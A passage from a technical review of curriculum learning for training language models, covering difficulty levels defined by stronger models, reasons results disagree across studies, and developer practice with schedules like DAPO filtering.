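Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, define difficulty by what successively stronger models can do. A "transitional problem" at level k is one that every model below level k fails and every model at level k or above solves. For example, if models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fail a problem and those with 7, 14 and 32 billion solve it, the problem belongs to the 7-billion model's level. They exclude problems with an irregular pattern, such as one that a weak model solves and a stronger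 one fails.

Inamdar and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K problems chosen in this way. Training from the easiest level to the hardest beat random order on the same problems, and random order usually beat training from hardest to easiest. The comparison with random order separates the effect of order from the effect of choosing these problems. They found the same ranking with a model that predicts chess moves. In chess, training on problems from the next level up was also almost always the best way to improve at that level.

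They gave every level the same amount of training and didn't compare different paces. The method also needs a series of stronger models, though these could be saved versions of the learner from an earlier training run. A designer with no model that can solve the hardest problems couldn't rank those problems.

### Why do the results disagree?

The success rate at the start explains much of the variation in Parashar and colleagues' experiments. We can use the smallest model's average accuracy at each level to estimate how often a group of eight in the even mixture would have given no signal at first. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst schedules in the earlier table.

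| Task | Starting accuracy, easiest to hardest | No signal at first | Gap between schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 93% | 33 points |
| Countdown | 16%, 6%, 2%, 0.1% | 69% | 25 points |
| MATH | 40%, 28%, 23%, 18% | 11% | 2 points |

The true shares of groups without a signal are higher, because problems within a level differ, but the choice of schedule clearly mattered most where the model started with almost no rewards. In Mordig and colleagues' chain problems, Llama3.2-1B started at 95% on the easiest training level and 39% on the hardest. By the same estimate, only about 16% of groups gave no signal, so a curriculum had few wasted groups to avoid.

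A low starting success rate on the hard problems doesn't by itself make order matter. On the "parts" problems, Llama3.2-1B solved only 4% of the hardest training problems at first and reached 94% with either order. It had started at 59% on the easier levels, with no gaps in difficulty between those and the hardest one. Huang and colleagues' multiplication experiments suggest that a mixture works well in this situation.

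The range of problems matters too. *Learning from Less* (2026) found that, within 300 training steps, data of mixed difficulty was up to five times as sample-efficient as easy data alone. *CircuitLens* (2026) used signals from inside the model to select problems. This gained up to 2.9% over random selection when the collection was diverse, but had no detectable effect when it was narrow. The kind of problem that helped a 7-billion-parameter model was too hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

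Forgetting may explain some of the other differences. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, measured how much training on one level improves another. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients on levels i and j, their measure is

(gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ).

A value of 1 means a small update on level j helps level i as much as practising level i itself, and a negative value means the update hurts level i. In supervised fine-tuning on Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles also improved the easier levels, and a strict curriculum beat random order by 20.5% to 16.4%. On programming problems, training on the hardest level helped the easier ones much less, and random order beat the strict curriculum by 60.7% to 58.0%. Similar transfer from harder to easier problems may have protected Mordig and colleagues' models from forgetting,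 because their long problems use every skill that the short ones need.

Difficulty labels also become outdated. In Li and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, only 21% of the problems that were of medium difficulty at the start were still in that range at the end. Part of this change is noise, since even with 32 attempts, an estimated success rate of 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a one-in-five chance of being labeled medium. Despite the outdated labels, the fixed easy-to-hard order did better than random order.

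Labelling can also use more compute than the curriculum saves. Li and colleagues made 32 attempts at each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems before training, or about 239,000 attempts. One pass of GRPO with eight attempts per problem takes about 60,000 attempts. The labels are worth this compute only if many training runs share them or the researchers need them for another purpose. Li and colleagues needed them to study how difficulty changes.

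A curriculum might also lose its advantage if the baseline already drops groups that give no signal, as DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does. When Parashar and colleagues added their Gaussian schedule to DAPO, accuracy on four-move Blocksworld plans still rose from 89.3% to 98.8%, but accuracy on the third level of MATH rose by only about a point. Filtering keeps groups with no signal from taking up space in an update, but only after the model has generated the attempts. The selector in Goldilocks RL avoids many of those attempts, which may be one reason it succeeded where Liang and colleagues' filters did not.

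### What developers report

Developers do use curricula. According to Parashar and colleagues, several projects in 2025, including Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, trained models on easy tasks first and switched to hard ones after a fixed number of steps. DAPO's developers published their filter as part of a complete training system.

Such reports show what developers chose to do, but they are weak evidence that the curriculum itself helped. Liang and colleagues point out that a new training system often changes the starting model, the prompts, the answer checker and the amount of compute at once. When they held these constant, a stricter version of DAPO's filter had no clear advantage over uniform training.
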